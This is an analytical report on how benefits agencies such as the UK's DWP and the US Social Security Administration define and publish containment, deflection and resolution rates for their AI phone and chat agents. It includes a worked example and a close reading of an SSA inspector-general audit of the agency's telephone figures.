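# What counts as resolution when AI agents handle citizens' benefit inquiries

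## What do citizens ask about benefits, and what can an AI agent do for them?

Public agencies that pay pensions, disability benefits, food assistance and other support increasingly use AI agents to answer some of the questions people ask about these benefits. An AI agent in this setting is phone or chat software that interprets what a person says or types and then replies, looks something up, or passes the person on. Agencies publish figures for how much work the software takes off their staff. The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays federal retirement and disability benefits, reported that 90% of calls were "resolved" by self-service or callback (SSA, 2026). Nine months later, it reported that call routing and voice recognition were "handling" 40% of calls (*Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026*, 2026). Neither word has an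 agreed meaning. Whether a call that ended also settled the person's matter depends on what the person wanted and what the software had the power to do about it.

### How a benefit runs, from the claimant's side

Every benefit has eligibility rules. A state pension usually depends on age and past contributions, a disability benefit on a medical condition and its effects, and a means-tested benefit on income, savings and who lives in the household. Someone who may qualify makes a claim, with proof of identity and whatever evidence the rules require. The date of the claim often matters, because many benefits pay only from that day or shortly before it. The agency then decides whether to award the benefit and sends a letter with its decision. If it awards the benefit, regular payments begin.

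From then on the claimant must report changes, such as a new address, a new job or a partner moving in. Many benefits also come up for renewal, when the claimant has to return a form or attend an interview to show that they still qualify. Someone who misses that step can lose the benefit while still eligible, which is one form of procedural denial. A claimant who thinks a decision is wrong can challenge it, normally within a deadline, by first asking the agency to reconsider and then appealing to an independent judge or tribunal.

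Processing mistakes lead to underpayments and overpayments. If a claimant reports a rise in earnings in March and the agency doesn't enter it until July, the agency will have paid too much for four months, and it will often deduct the excess from later payments. The claimant may learn of the error long after the phone call in which it began, which may have seemed satisfactory at the time.

### Kinds of inquiry and their correct endings

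The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) administers the British state pension and a range of working-age and disability benefits for around 20 million people. According to DWP's *Conversational AI Platform* (2026), a tender notice for new phone software, people contact it to start, validate, change or query a claim. Dividing these reasons slightly more finely helps in judging how a contact ended.

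| Inquiry | For example | A correct ending |
|---|---|---|
| General rules | Does part-time work affect this benefit? | An accurate answer, with any exception that applies to this person |
| Status of a claim | Where is my claim up to? | The true state of the claim, what is missing, and who has to supply it by when |
| A change to report | I have a new bank account. | The new details on the record from the right date, correct payments afterwards, and a receipt |
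| A new claim | Can I get help with my rent? | A valid claim with the earliest date the rules allow, or a correct "you are not entitled" |
| A disputed decision | I don't owe this money. | A challenge lodged in time and then a fresh decision, or a sound explanation that leaves the right to challenge intact |

Only inquiries about general rules can reliably be resolved within the conversation. The others are resolved when the agency updates its records, sometimes weeks later. Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote Alaskan town, had closed her old bank account and needed to give SSA the details of a new one. According to *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, an article from AARP, the American membership organisation for older people, she called her local office and the national line repeatedly without reaching anyone. She said the callback she requested never came. The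 online portal failed to recognise her middle initial and then locked her out, so even accurate directions to the website would not have helped. Meanwhile, SSA had paused her payments. A senator's office eventually resolved the problem.

Correctly telling a caller that they are not entitled to a benefit is a proper resolution, and a measure that counted only people who went on to receive money would wrongly mark it as a failure. But a mistaken refusal sounds the same on the phone, and a caller who believes it may never claim. A good answer therefore includes the reason, any other benefit that might fit, and the option of claiming anyway. That option matters because people can usually challenge only a formal decision, so a caller who is talked out of claiming has nothing to appeal.

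General and personal questions are also harder to separate than they look in a table. KFF Health News reported on John McGing, a former SSA employee who called on his son's behalf to ask how to prevent overpayments that the government might later take back. A useful answer probably depends on the son's benefits and circumstances, though the question could pass for one about rules. The bot gave McGing stock replies to generic questions until it malfunctioned and put him through to a person.

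Personal questions may well make up most of the traffic. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), a set of briefing notes for a parliamentary hearing, estimates that about 80% of the calls the agency receives concern the caller's own account and about 20% are general. The agency is a tax authority that also handles child benefit claims, so a pensions or disability line could have a different mix. If the mix is similar, software with no access to personal records can finish only about one call in five. For the rest, it can explain the next step but can't ensure that the caller completes it.

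### Four levels of automation

What an AI agent can resolve depends on the data it can access and the authority the agency has given it. Both grow as the software moves from routing calls to answering general questions, then looking up records, and finally completing transactions.

Routing needs only the caller's words and a list of places to send the caller. DWP's Conversational Platform, which takes about a million calls a month, is one example. According to DWP's public transparency record, the system asks what the person is calling about, and speech recognition turns the reply into text. Another model matches the text to an "intent", one of a set of reasons for calling. DWP built that set from 80,000 utterances captured on its benefit lines in a single week. Each intent leads to an action that staff have chosen in advance, such as playing information about GOV.UK, the government's website,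 or transferring the call to a particular team. The system repeats these steps until the call ends or the transfer goes through. Sending a caller to another channel, such as GOV.UK, instead of to a member of staff is called deflection.

The system may mishear a caller's reason for calling and route them to the wrong team or web page. DWP keeps reports of what callers said and what the system did, and uses these reports to retune it. A member of staff has to take over when the reason matches none of the system's intents or when the caller asks for a person.

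Answering general questions requires up-to-date guidance but no personal data. The software may state a rule but has no authority to decide how it applies to the person asking. GOV.UK Chat, an assistant from the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), answers questions of this kind. According to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), it draws only on GOV.UK guidance, does not answer questions outside that guidance, and asks a clarifying question when the wording is ambiguous. It also filters out personal information that users type in and does not attempt to give advice, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Some people in the pilots wanted an adviser who could see their details, which GDS could not offer. GDS says it is working on a handover to departments' support staff.

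To look up a record, the software must first establish who is calling and have permission to disclose what it finds. On DWP's phone line, the platform asks callers security questions before they reach an adviser and passes each answer to a separate system, which returns only a yes or a no. The platform can also tell callers the amount and date of their next payment inside the interactive voice response (IVR), the automated part of the phone line. That fully answers a caller who wants to know when the money will arrive, but it doesn't resolve the problem for someone who thinks the payment is too low. Staff have to take over when the identity check fails or the caller disputes the record.

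Completing a transaction means changing the citizen's record, and a mistake can cause money to be paid or collected in error. The software needs stronger proof of identity, authority to accept the change on the agency's behalf, and a log that lets staff reverse errors. Some transactions are well suited to automation. For example, the Canada Revenue Agency lets people who owe $1,000 or more set up a payment plan in their online account without talking to a collections officer, though they can still ask to speak to one.

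Security rules, however, can undo much of the convenience. The consumer finance site FinanceBuzz reports that anyone who wants to change bank details with SSA by phone must first generate a one-time code on the agency's website, a rule SSA adopted because thieves hold so much stolen personal data. The precaution is reasonable, but it means that someone who cannot get online can no longer make the change by phone. Similarly, under the policy SSA (2025) announced, someone who claims by phone and whose application shows irregularities must prove their identity in person before the claim can proceed.

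Some matters need a person however good the software is. Kristen Dama, a legal-aid lawyer in Philadelphia, told AARP that AI could approve disability claims where the applicant plainly meets the standard, but that she worried about an algorithm finding someone not disabled with no human involved. That distinction seems right to me, because a wrong approval costs public money that the agency may recover, while a wrong refusal can leave a sick person without an income. Dama also said that many of her clients have mental health or cognitive problems and need someone trained to help them work out what they are asking. Risk of harm is another reason to involve staff. DWP runs a tool that flags messages in the online accounts of people on Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, where contact from a case manager might reduce such a risk. A person then answers the flagged messages.

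### Systems in use in late 2026

Fixed-answer systems play or display text that staff wrote beforehand. Generative systems compose a new reply each time, usually from a set of official pages. Agentic systems carry out steps on the user's behalf, and few have moved beyond trials.

- United Kingdom, phone: DWP's Conversational Platform gives fixed answers, routes calls and offers some record lookup. In January 2026 DWP invited bids for a call-steering platform worth an estimated £19.5 million before tax, with a planned start in July.
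- United Kingdom, app: GOV.UK Chat is generative and runs on Anthropic's Claude models. It launched officially on 14 May 2026, and GDS lists benefits among the three topics in most demand. The app had 563,000 registered users that month, who have to opt in to the chat, according to Trendall (2026), in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. GDS still called the tool experimental in August, in GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026).
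- United Kingdom, trials: Anthropic is working with the government on an agentic assistant that guides people through official processes, starting with employment support.
- United States, phone: SSA's national line has had a voice bot since April 2025. Callers with complicated problems can say "agent", which in call centres means a human.
- United States, web: America.gov, a generative assistant, opened on 29 September 2026 and needs no account. Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, reported a promise of forms, applications and renewals by early 2027. For now it only gives information, including on benefits and eligibility, as Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, noted. An executive order requires agencies to integrate many of their services with it, according to Robles (2026), in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’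 digital front door*.
- Canada: the Canada Revenue Agency has a generative chatbot in beta, and in autumn 2025 it set out to widen the chatbot's sources from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000. Transactions happen separately, in the user's online account.
- Ukraine: the government app Diia has an agentic assistant in beta. Mykhailo Fedorov, as digital minister, described it in Biometric Update's *Chatbots to assume active role in government operations* as providing government services directly within the chat.

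AARP describes SSA's phone bot as generative, but when AARP asked it how to estimate a benefit, the replies read like stored passages that pointed to the website. McGing had much the same experience. The bot may use a generative model to interpret questions but reply with fixed answers. The label "AI" alone is therefore little help in judging what a system can finish.

### Why measures from shops and banks transfer badly

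Businesses have used similar assistants for years to book flights, answer bank customers and recommend clothes. They commonly track the containment rate, the share of contacts that end without reaching a member of staff. This is a crude measure for businesses too, but they can check it against other figures, such as sales, which fall when customers who cannot get help buy elsewhere.

A person who needs a disability benefit has no second agency to try. They can call again, find an advice charity, ask a politician, or give up. Bad service therefore does not reduce demand as it would for a shop, and may even increase it. The Canada Revenue Agency acknowledges that when it cannot keep up, people call repeatedly, which makes it even harder for anyone to get through.

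Abandoned inquiries also affect a benefits agency differently from a shop, because the agency saves staff time when a claimant gives up, while the shop loses a sale. If the claim was valid, the government also keeps the money it would have paid. DWP calls deflection, by which it means moving people to cheaper digital channels, the most effective way to reduce costs. This doesn't imply that DWP wants to leave anyone unpaid, but the saving on the call looks the same whether the person found the answer online or stopped trying.

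The contrast with business has limits, because an insurer also saves money when a customer drops a valid claim. Insurance may therefore be a closer comparison than retail. Public money is not always saved when a claimant gives up, since a change they fail to report can lead to an overpayment that staff must trace and recover. But a shopper knows whether the parcel arrived, while a claimant who is wrongly told they do not qualify may have no reason to complain or call back. That call can look like a success in the phone system's records.

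## How is a call turned into a containment or resolution rate?

A phone system records events such as a line opening, someone speaking, a recording playing and the line closing. To calculate a containment or resolution rate, an agency has to sort those events into successes and failures, and it has a lot of freedom in how to do so. DWP has described its phone software in enough detail to follow a single call from start to finish.

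### One call through DWP's platform

According to *Conversational Platform*, a transparency record that DWP published in December 2025, the platform runs on software from the speech-technology company Omilia and does the job that touch-tone menus did on older DWP lines. Suppose a caller answers the platform's opening question with "I want to change my address", one of DWP's sample replies.

Once the software has matched the reply to an intent, such as "change of address", a component called the dialogue manager selects a recorded prompt to play. The system records each step in a database and keeps the audio.

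The system may then signpost, by directing the caller to GOV.UK or helping them log in to their online account. It may offer self-service and complete the task during the call, or transfer the caller to an adviser with the intent attached to the call.

At the level of the phone network, though, a call can end in only two ways. To transfer a call, the platform sends a REFER message, which hands the connection to the contact centre. If the call closes without a transfer, a BYE message goes out instead. An analyst could calculate a containment rate without knowing what any of the callers wanted, by dividing the number of BYEs by the total number of BYEs and REFERs.

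Suppose three people call to change their address. The first hears directions to the website and makes the change that evening. The second hears the same directions but can't log in. The third gives up while the system is still asking questions. All three calls end in a BYE. The step-by-step entries would identify the third caller because they show which prompts had played. But the other two calls look identical in the phone records, and DWP could tell them apart only by checking whether the address on the case record had changed.

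The platform takes a sizeable share of DWP's calls. In *Departmental Response Times* (2026), from Hansard, the UK Parliament's official record, the minister Andrew Western said DWP answered some 43 million calls in 2024–25, an answering rate of 86%. That implies about 50 million incoming calls a year, and the platform's million a month would be roughly a quarter of them. This share is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different periods and may not cover the same phone lines.

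### The performance figures DWP publishes

DWP gives three figures for the platform: 97% speech recognition success, a 9% increase in deflection, and a 21% increase in right-first-time routing. It gives no baseline, denominator or date for any of them. DWP retunes the speech recognition every month and updates the language model every quarter, so the undated figures may describe a version of the system that is no longer in use.

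The 97% could be the share of words the software transcribes correctly, or the share of replies it understands well enough to act on. If it is the share of replies, and each call contains one reply, the software fails on about 30,000 calls a month. Those failures are probably more common among some callers than others. A benefits line gets more calls than most from people whose speech is affected by illness or disability, and the rate for them could be much lower than 97%.

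A "9% increase" in deflection can also mean two things. Suppose the platform used to send 20% of callers to another channel. A relative increase of 9% would raise that to 21.8%, or 18,000 more deflected calls per million. An increase of nine percentage points would raise it to 29%, or 90,000 more per million. Neither figure measures how many of the extra callers found what they needed on the other channel.

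Right-first-time routing is the most useful of these measures for the caller, since a person who reaches the correct team doesn't have to explain the problem twice. But DWP can use it only to check that the call reached the right team, not whether the adviser then settled the matter.

None of these figures measures what happens to the claimant. The software could correctly recognise our caller's request and send them to GOV.UK, which would improve both the recognition and deflection figures. But the old address could still be on file, and the next decision letter would go to the wrong house. PublicTechnology's *DWP targets use of digital in identifying and supporting customer needs* (2025) reports that Sir Peter Schofield, DWP's top civil servant, wrote to MPs that the service was "already performing well" and would go to more phone lines, but the article gives no numbers to support that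 judgement.

### The replacement contract

A contract could fill this gap by requiring the supplier to report what happened to callers. The public documents for DWP's contracts don't show whether any of them does this. Omilia won the original contract, worth £5.1 million, which ran from March 2022 to February 2025 (DWP, 2022). In September 2024 the department hired another company, Sabio, to support the platform for a year at a cost of £901,000. The contract notice calls this an "outcome based" contract but does not name the outcomes (DWP, 2024).

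When DWP began consulting suppliers about a replacement in June 2025, it expected to spend £9 million before tax over up to six years, according to its notice to potential bidders, *Conversational Platform* (2025). By the time the tender opened in January 2026, the estimate for the same length of contract had more than doubled to £19.5 million. DWP's *Planned procurement notice* (2025) attributes the increase to new forecasts of the department's use of the system and further analysis of pricing. If the £19.5 million covers all six years and the volume stays at a million calls a month, the platform will cost about 27p a call. Higher use would lower the cost per call.

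In its tender notice, DWP wants the software to guide each citizen to "the most effective outcome", which it lists as the right member of staff first time, personalised call deflection, or self-service. All of these are places where a call can go. Under this wording, a caller who wanted to change their address would have had an effective outcome if the system had sent them to a suitable web page, even if the address was never changed.

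DWP will choose the bid with the lowest price per quality point, which is its whole-life cost divided by its quality score. A bid of £18 million that scores 80 would cost £225,000 a point and would beat a bid of £15 million that scores 60, at £250,000 a point. A better system can therefore win at a higher price, so the choice depends heavily on how quality is scored. For the shortlist, DWP scored bidders on case studies of earlier work, under headings such as solution design, integration, and tuning and continuous improvement. No heading specifically covers what happened to callers, although bidders could have included it. The performance levels that the supplier must meet are in a draft contract on DWP's procurement portal, not in the notice.

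DWP planned to decide by 1 June 2026. On 25 May, the official list of notices for the procurement still had no award on it, so it does not show whether Omilia kept the work. A much larger DWP contract is easy to confuse with this one. The Stack's *Two UK SMEs win £221m call centre contract with DWP* reports that Route 101 and NiCE won a £221 million deal to modernise the department's contact centres, which have some 40,000 staff. That deal covers the wider contact-centre system, and DWP tendered for the conversational software separately.

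### Four rates and their formulas

Agencies and software companies use four main rates to describe how contacts end. Each is a fraction, which becomes a percentage when multiplied by 100.

- Containment rate = contacts that end in the automated system without reaching staff ÷ all contacts that enter the system
- Deflection rate = contacts sent to another channel instead of to staff ÷ all contacts that enter the system
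- Resolution rate = contacts counted as having settled the person's question ÷ all contacts that enter the system
- First contact resolution = people whose matter was settled in one contact ÷ all people who made contact about a matter

Companies do not agree on what "containment" and "resolution" mean. In *What is containment rate in a contact center?*, Chris Silver (2026), an executive at Parloa, which sells AI phone agents, counts only "resolved" interactions in the numerator of the containment rate. The customer must have completed the task and have nothing left to do. This excludes callers who abandon the call, switch to email or web chat, or call again about the same issue within 24 hours. Silver's definition of containment is therefore a strict definition of resolution. *Your contact center AI is succeeding, but are your customers still suffering?*, an opinion piece by Angselius Schönbeck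 in the trade publication CX Network, describes the looser practice of counting any call that ended without a transfer, even if the caller hung up in frustration. The formula above follows the looser practice because it matches what a phone system can record unaided.

"Deflection" also has more than one meaning. DWP uses it to mean moving the caller to another channel. Silver uses it for every interaction kept away from staff, whether or not it was resolved, which is close to what Angselius Schönbeck calls containment. Two agencies could therefore publish "deflection rates" that measure very different things.

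The rate also depends on which callers are included in the denominator. Silver warns against leaving out callers who ask for a person straight away, since removing them raises the rate without any change in the service. Excluding them has some merit if the aim is to test the software, because it never had a chance to help them. But an agency that reports to the public on its phone service has to account for everyone who called.

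The table shows how some common endings count under each of the four rates. "Silence" means the person says or types nothing more and the system eventually closes the contact.

| What happens | Containment | Deflection | Resolution | First contact resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person gets an answer, then silence or a hang-up | Counts | Counts only if the answer was to use another channel | Counts only if the agency takes silence as a yes | Unknown until the person answers a survey or makes contact again |
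| The person hangs up before any answer | Counts, unless the agency removes abandoned calls | Does not count | Should not count, but does if the agency treats every call without a transfer as resolved | Does not count |
| The system transfers the person to staff | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count for the software, but may count for the phone line as a whole | Counts if the adviser settles the matter |
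| The system promises a callback and ends the call | Counts if the record closes there | Does not count | Should count only once the callback has settled the matter | Depends on whether the agency treats the callback as part of the first contact |

A hang-up can count for or against the agency depending on when it happens. If a caller gives up in the queue for an adviser, the agency will normally record an abandoned call, which counts against it. DWP's in-house call centres had 5.3 million of these in 2023–24, according to a National Audit Office figure that The Stack cites. If the same caller gives up a minute or two earlier, while still talking to the software, the call can be recorded as contained, which counts in the agency's favour even though the caller is no better off.

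A transfer lowers the containment rate even when it is the right outcome. Someone who disputes a debt, for example, usually needs a member of staff, so the software has done well if it recognises the dispute and quickly finds the right team. On a benefits line, where most questions may depend on the caller's own record, a low containment rate may simply mean that the software is correctly transferring calls it can't resolve.

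A promised callback splits one matter across two records, the incoming call and the later outgoing one. Social Security Scotland's *Telephony and webchat management information to March 2026* (2026) reports callback volumes, waiting times and handling times separately from those for incoming calls. This is good practice because it keeps a promised callback from being counted as a finished call. To know whether each promise was kept, an agency must also link the two records. Otherwise, the call from Dolores Taylor, the Alaskan pensioner whose callback from SSA never came, would appear only as one that ended normally.

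Containment, deflection and resolution rates also usually count contacts, whereas first contact resolution counts people. Someone who calls on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and gives up on the automated system each time, adds three contained calls to the total. First contact resolution would record one person whose matter remains open. That makes it the better measure, but the agency must either recognise that the three calls came from the same person about the same matter or survey callers. Surveys miss people who don't reply, and someone who has just given up on the automated system is unlikely to answer questions about it. Angselius Schönbeck remarks that first call resolution has always been harder to measure than vendors claim.

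### Who decides that a matter is resolved?

Resolution, unlike containment, requires a judgement about the caller's problem. The most direct rule is to let the caller decide. The system plays "Did that answer your question?" and counts a resolution only when the caller says yes. But many people hang up before they reply, and a yes can be mistaken, since a claimant who was confidently told a wrong rule has no particular reason to doubt it.

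Another rule counts a matter as resolved if the person gets an answer and does not ask for more help within a set time. That time may be minutes in a chat window, while on the phone the hang-up itself can serve as the signal. The rule is attractive for monthly reporting because it gives a result for every contact, but it counts callers who gave up the same way as those who were satisfied. Assuming that silence means resolution is fairly safe when someone asks for a payment date and hears it, but much less safe when someone asks why their payment has stopped.

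A language model can also judge from the transcript whether the reply dealt with the request. It can cover contacts in which the caller never confirmed anything, and it can catch obvious failures, such as a reply about pensions to a question about rent. But it usually has only the conversation to go on. If the software tells a caller that their new address is on file and the update then fails, the transcript will still look excellent. The model may also approve a wrong answer if it makes the same error about a benefit rule as the software.

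Parloa's published definition differs from the others because it considers what the customer does afterwards. Silver calls a contact "apparent containment" if the system logged it as complete but the person abandoned it, called back or switched channels. This is evidence only of how one company defines the term, not of how well its product works. The definition is stricter than anything DWP has published for its own platform, but it doesn't specify who decides that the customer completed the task. The article presents the German home-savings bank Schwäbisch Hall as a success story, citing 98% intent recognition accuracy and an authentication rate above 80%. Like DWP's 97%, these figures describe how well the software understood and identified callers, not whether it solved their problems.

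Angselius Schönbeck proposes a more concrete test: whether the AI did what the customer needed or only told them that it could be done. For a customer who called to change a delivery address, the test is whether the address was changed or the customer was only told how to change it. On DWP's platform, this would separate self-service from signposting, which a containment rate counts together. The same article goes too far when it describes containment as a measure of whether customers "gave up trying to reach a human", because many callers never wanted one. Someone who only wants to know when their pension will arrive may be glad to avoid the queue.

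### The same 1,000 calls, counted differently

Imagine that 1,000 people call a benefits line and each of them reaches the automated system first. The system transfers 400 to staff. The other 600 calls end in automation, as follows:

- 150 callers complete a transaction and confirm it
- 250 hear an answer and hang up
- 120 are sent to a website
- 80 hang up without an answer

The numbers are invented, but the definitions in the next table are ones that an agency or a supplier could plausibly use.

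| Published figure | Calls counted as a success | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | 600 that ended in automation | 1,000 | 60% |
| Deflection, as DWP defines it | 120 sent to the website | 1,000 | 12% |
| Deflection, as Silver defines it | 600 kept from staff | 1,000 | 60% |
| Resolution, silence counts | 150 confirmed and 250 who heard an answer | 1,000 | 40% |
| Resolution, silence does not count | 150 confirmed | 1,000 | 15% |
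| Resolution, silence counts, transfers left out | 150 confirmed and 250 who heard an answer | 600 | 67% |
| Resolution, silence does not count, transfers left out | 150 confirmed | 600 | 25% |

The resolution rate runs from 15% to 67%, though every row describes the same calls. Much of the gap comes from how each rate counts the 250 people who heard an answer and hung up, the biggest group in the automated system. Some of them certainly got what they wanted, but the phone records would look the same whether 40 or 240 did. An agency could narrow the range by checking how many of the 250 called again, though people who wrongly believe they have no claim may never call back.

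A looser rule could also assume that the 120 people sent to the website found their answer there, which would raise the resolution rate to 52% of all calls. If the agency added the 80 who hung up with no answer, on the grounds that they hadn't asked for a person, the rate would reach 60% and count the same calls as the containment rate.

Even the 150 confirmed transactions are not yet verified resolutions. The callers agreed that the system had recorded the right details, but someone would still have to check that the case record changed and that the next payment was correct. These calls have the strongest evidence of resolution in the example, but the actual resolution rate could be below 15%.

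First contact resolution can't be worked out from these figures, because it depends on what the advisers did with the 400 transferred calls. Suppose each call came from a different person and having to visit the website counts as a second contact. If the advisers settled none of the 400 matters and none of the 250 answers helped, first contact resolution would be 15%. If every transfer and every answer settled the matter, it would be 80%.

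The containment rate can also stay the same when service improves. Suppose the agency upgrades its software so that 50 of the 250 callers who used to hear instructions can now make the change during the call. Confirmed resolution rises from 15% to 20%, and those 50 people no longer have a task to finish on their own. Containment stays at 60% because their calls ended in automation both before and after the upgrade.

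The rate can also rise without any improvement in the system. Suppose the system contains 80% of calls about payment dates but only 20% of calls about disputed decisions. If the line gets equal numbers of each, overall containment is 50%. Before a public holiday, when payment dates move, three-quarters of the calls might be about dates, and containment would rise to 65% with the same software. Silver therefore recommends comparing rates within an organisation and by type of inquiry, and says that no universal benchmark exists. On a benefits line, the breakdown would also show possible problems. A containment rate of 90% is probably good for calls about payment dates, but the same rate for people who say they don't owe a debt would suggest that many of them never got to dispute it.

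## What do Social Security's telephone figures count and leave out?

Senator Elizabeth Warren requested an audit of the figures for SSA's national 800 number in July 2025, after her staff's test calls suggested that people waited much longer than SSA reported. For *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), auditors at the SSA Office of the Inspector General recalculated the figures from a full year of call data, covering fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). They concluded that SSA's published figures were accurate and that the service had improved. Their appendices also show how SSA defines each figure, and several definitions favor the agency.

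### Where 93.5 million calls went

SSA counts a caller as "served" if either staff or automation handled the call. The line received about 93.5 million calls in the year and served 67.8 million callers.

| How the call ended | Calls | Share of calls received | Share of callers "served" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation handled it | 34.7 million | 37% | 51% |
| Staff handled it by calling back | 23.8 million | 25% | 35% |
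| Staff handled it after the caller waited on hold | 9.3 million | 10% | 14% |
| Abandoned | 23 million | 25% | – |
| Busy message | 3 million | 3% | – |

Automation's share is 37% if failed calls are included in the total and 51% if they are left out. The higher figure can also rise when the service gets worse. If another million callers had given up while waiting for staff, automation's share of the callers served would have been slightly larger.

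AARP reported that automated self-service handled 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls to the 800 number in September 2025. But the auditors list 5.1 million as the number of callers served that month, so that total leaves out calls that failed.

In a letter to Congress, SSA's commissioner, Frank Bisignano (2025), wrote that "nearly 90%" of calls were "resolved" through self-service or callbacks. SSA's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* gives the same figure but uses the word "handled". The table also helps to explain this figure, because its first two rows add up to 86% of callers served, though only 63% of calls received. Neither percentage measures how many problems were solved. Callbacks also aren't self-service, because a member of staff still does the work.

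By June 2026 the figure had fallen to "nearly 74 percent", according to Bisignano's written testimony to a House committee, *Statement for the Record* (2026). The measure treats callbacks as resolutions, and SSA offers a callback only when it expects a wait of more than five minutes. Answering calls faster therefore reduces callbacks and can lower the figure, so the drop doesn't mean that service got worse.

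### What does automation have to do to "handle" a call?

Callers can use the automated menu to check a claim, verify their benefits, order a replacement Medicare card, or request certain forms and pamphlets. The phone system also includes a conversational bot that answers 74 frequently asked questions.

According to the audit, SSA counts a call as handled by the IVR if automation served the caller and the system did not route them to staff. It counts a call as abandoned in the IVR if the caller hung up before getting any response or completing a task. A call therefore seems to count as handled if the caller hangs up after a single answer, even a wrong or irrelevant one, so SSA in effect assumes that the answer settled the matter.

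This rule is still stricter than pure containment because it excludes people who hang up before hearing anything useful. Between May and September 2025, 3.8 million did so. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) puts them at 2% of all callers, but they made up about 11% of the calls received in those five months. Automation handled around 10 million calls over the same period, so more than a quarter of the calls that ended inside the automated system ended without an answer or a completed task.

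The other 10 million are harder to interpret because the total counts a caller who ordered a Medicare card the same as one who heard a recorded answer to the wrong question. SSA told the auditors that it routinely reviews transcripts of automated calls to find problems, but the audit includes no results from those reviews. It also doesn't report completed tasks and recorded answers separately, so it doesn't show how many callers at least finished a task.

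### The uncorrected count

Until April 2025, SSA counted each response from its automated system as a handled call. If a caller asked how to replace a Social Security card and then asked for the address of a local office, SSA recorded two handled calls. SSA then began counting each call once, and the auditors accepted the automation figures for May to September as accurate.

SSA did not correct the annual total. In a footnote to its performance report, SSA says the 35 million automated calls for fiscal 2025 still include responses for October to April. The auditors' annual total also includes these responses. The auditors' monthly figures for callers served in those seven months add up to 42,182,939, the same number as in a table that SSA later sent to Senator Susan Collins. In that table, 24.7 million of these callers used self-service.

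More than 70% of the year's automated "calls" therefore come from the months with the old method. In those months, automation appears to have handled 42% of the calls received. From May onwards, with the new method, it handled about 29%. At 29% all year, the automated total would have been around 27 million instead of 34.7 million.

That estimate is rough because the two periods differed in other ways. The Social Security Fairness Act, which became law in January 2025, changed the benefits of more than three million people and led to a surge of calls. Those callers may have used automation more or less than usual. SSA also introduced its AI phone bot in April, just as it was changing the count, so comparing the months before and after can't show how many extra calls the bot handled.

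Comparisons with the previous year are even less certain. According to the audit, automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal 2025, nearly a tenfold increase. But the table for Senator Collins shows 6.7 million self-service callers in the first seven months of fiscal 2024, or about 960,000 a month. In the same months of fiscal 2026, with the corrected method, there were 13.2 million. By those figures, the number of self-service callers roughly doubled in two years.

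The widely repeated claim that SSA served 65% more callers in fiscal 2025 has similar problems. The 2025 total of 67.8 million callers served includes the uncorrected responses. A 65% rise also implies that SSA served about 41 million callers in fiscal 2024, but its performance report gives 31.8 million, which would make the rise 113%. The auditors did not check the fiscal 2024 data.

### Abandoned calls that don't add up

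The audit's figures for abandoned calls are inconsistent. The annual breakdown lists 23 million abandoned calls, including those where people gave up on hold or in the automated system. Elsewhere, the auditors report 21.3 million calls abandoned in the queue for staff and 3.8 million in the automated system, for a total of 25.1 million. The 3.8 million covers only five months because SSA had no reliable count for the earlier months.

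The figure of 23 million abandoned calls is likely the remainder after subtracting the other categories from the total. Subtracting 67.8 million served callers and 3 million busy messages from 93.5 million calls leaves 22.7 million. If so, each additional response that SSA counted as a handled call also lowered the count of abandoned calls by one.

The numbers fit this explanation well. With 27 million automated calls instead of 34.7 million, the remainder would be about 30 million. Extending the five-month rate of IVR hang-ups to the whole year and adding the 21.3 million hang-ups from the queue gives about the same total. Both figures are projections from a few months of data and could agree by chance. If they are right, about a third of calls were abandoned, rather than a quarter.

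"Abandoned" is a misleading word for some of these calls. SSA uses it when the caller hangs up while on hold, when the caller doesn't answer any of three callbacks, or when staff don't get to the callback that day. In the last case, SSA cancels the request instead of carrying it over to the next day. That may be what happened to Dolores Taylor, the Alaskan pensioner who said her callback never came. If so, SSA would have recorded her call as abandoned even though SSA itself cancelled the callback.

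The audit doesn't separate the three situations, so nobody outside SSA can tell how many callbacks the agency cancelled. The audit does show a large improvement during 2025, as calls abandoned in the queue fell from 3.4 million in January to 911,000 in September.

### An 87% resolution rate for some callers

SSA's one figure for first contact resolution comes from a survey after the call. Of the callers who answered the relevant question in fiscal 2025, 87% said their issue was resolved on the first contact.

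SSA offered the survey only to callers who spoke to staff, which excluded people who used only automation, gave up, or got a busy message. The survey could therefore cover at most the roughly 33 million calls that staff handled, about 35% of those received. The audit gives no response rate, so the 87% could be based on far fewer responses.

If the people who replied were typical of everyone who reached staff, staff would have resolved about 29 million matters on the first contact, or 31% of all calls received. The true rate for the whole line could be higher, because automation must have settled some matters too, but the survey doesn't cover those. SSA instead collects opinions on automated calls through a form on its website. Callers who phoned because they couldn't use the website are unlikely to fill it in.

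The 87% is reasonable evidence that most callers who reached staff and replied were satisfied that their problem was solved. The figure may not hold for difficult cases. In *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026), a June survey of people who represent claimants, nearly half said they could "rarely" or "never" resolve a client's issue with one contact. Clients tend to go to a representative after their own attempts have failed, so one would expect worse results from this group than from callers in general.

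### How a two-hour wait becomes zero

SSA's main measure of phone service is the average speed of answer, which it describes as the average time callers actively wait on hold before they speak to an employee. This measure leaves out the time between accepting a callback offer and getting the call. If a caller accepts the first offer, SSA records a wait of zero. If the caller holds for a while and accepts a later offer, SSA counts only the time on hold.

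This has a big effect because staff used callbacks to reach 72% of the callers they served. The table shows SSA's average and the two waits that callers experienced, in minutes. The annual hold time is from Nextgov, and the other figures are from the audit.

| | Fiscal 2025 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 15 | 30 | 7 |
| Hold time for callers who stayed on the line | 59 | 100 | 19 |
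| Wait for a callback | 109 | 152 | 62 |

Counting 9.3 million callers as waiting 59 minutes and 23.8 million as waiting zero gives an average of about 17 minutes, close to the official annual average of 15. Counting callback waits at their actual length would raise the average to about 95 minutes.

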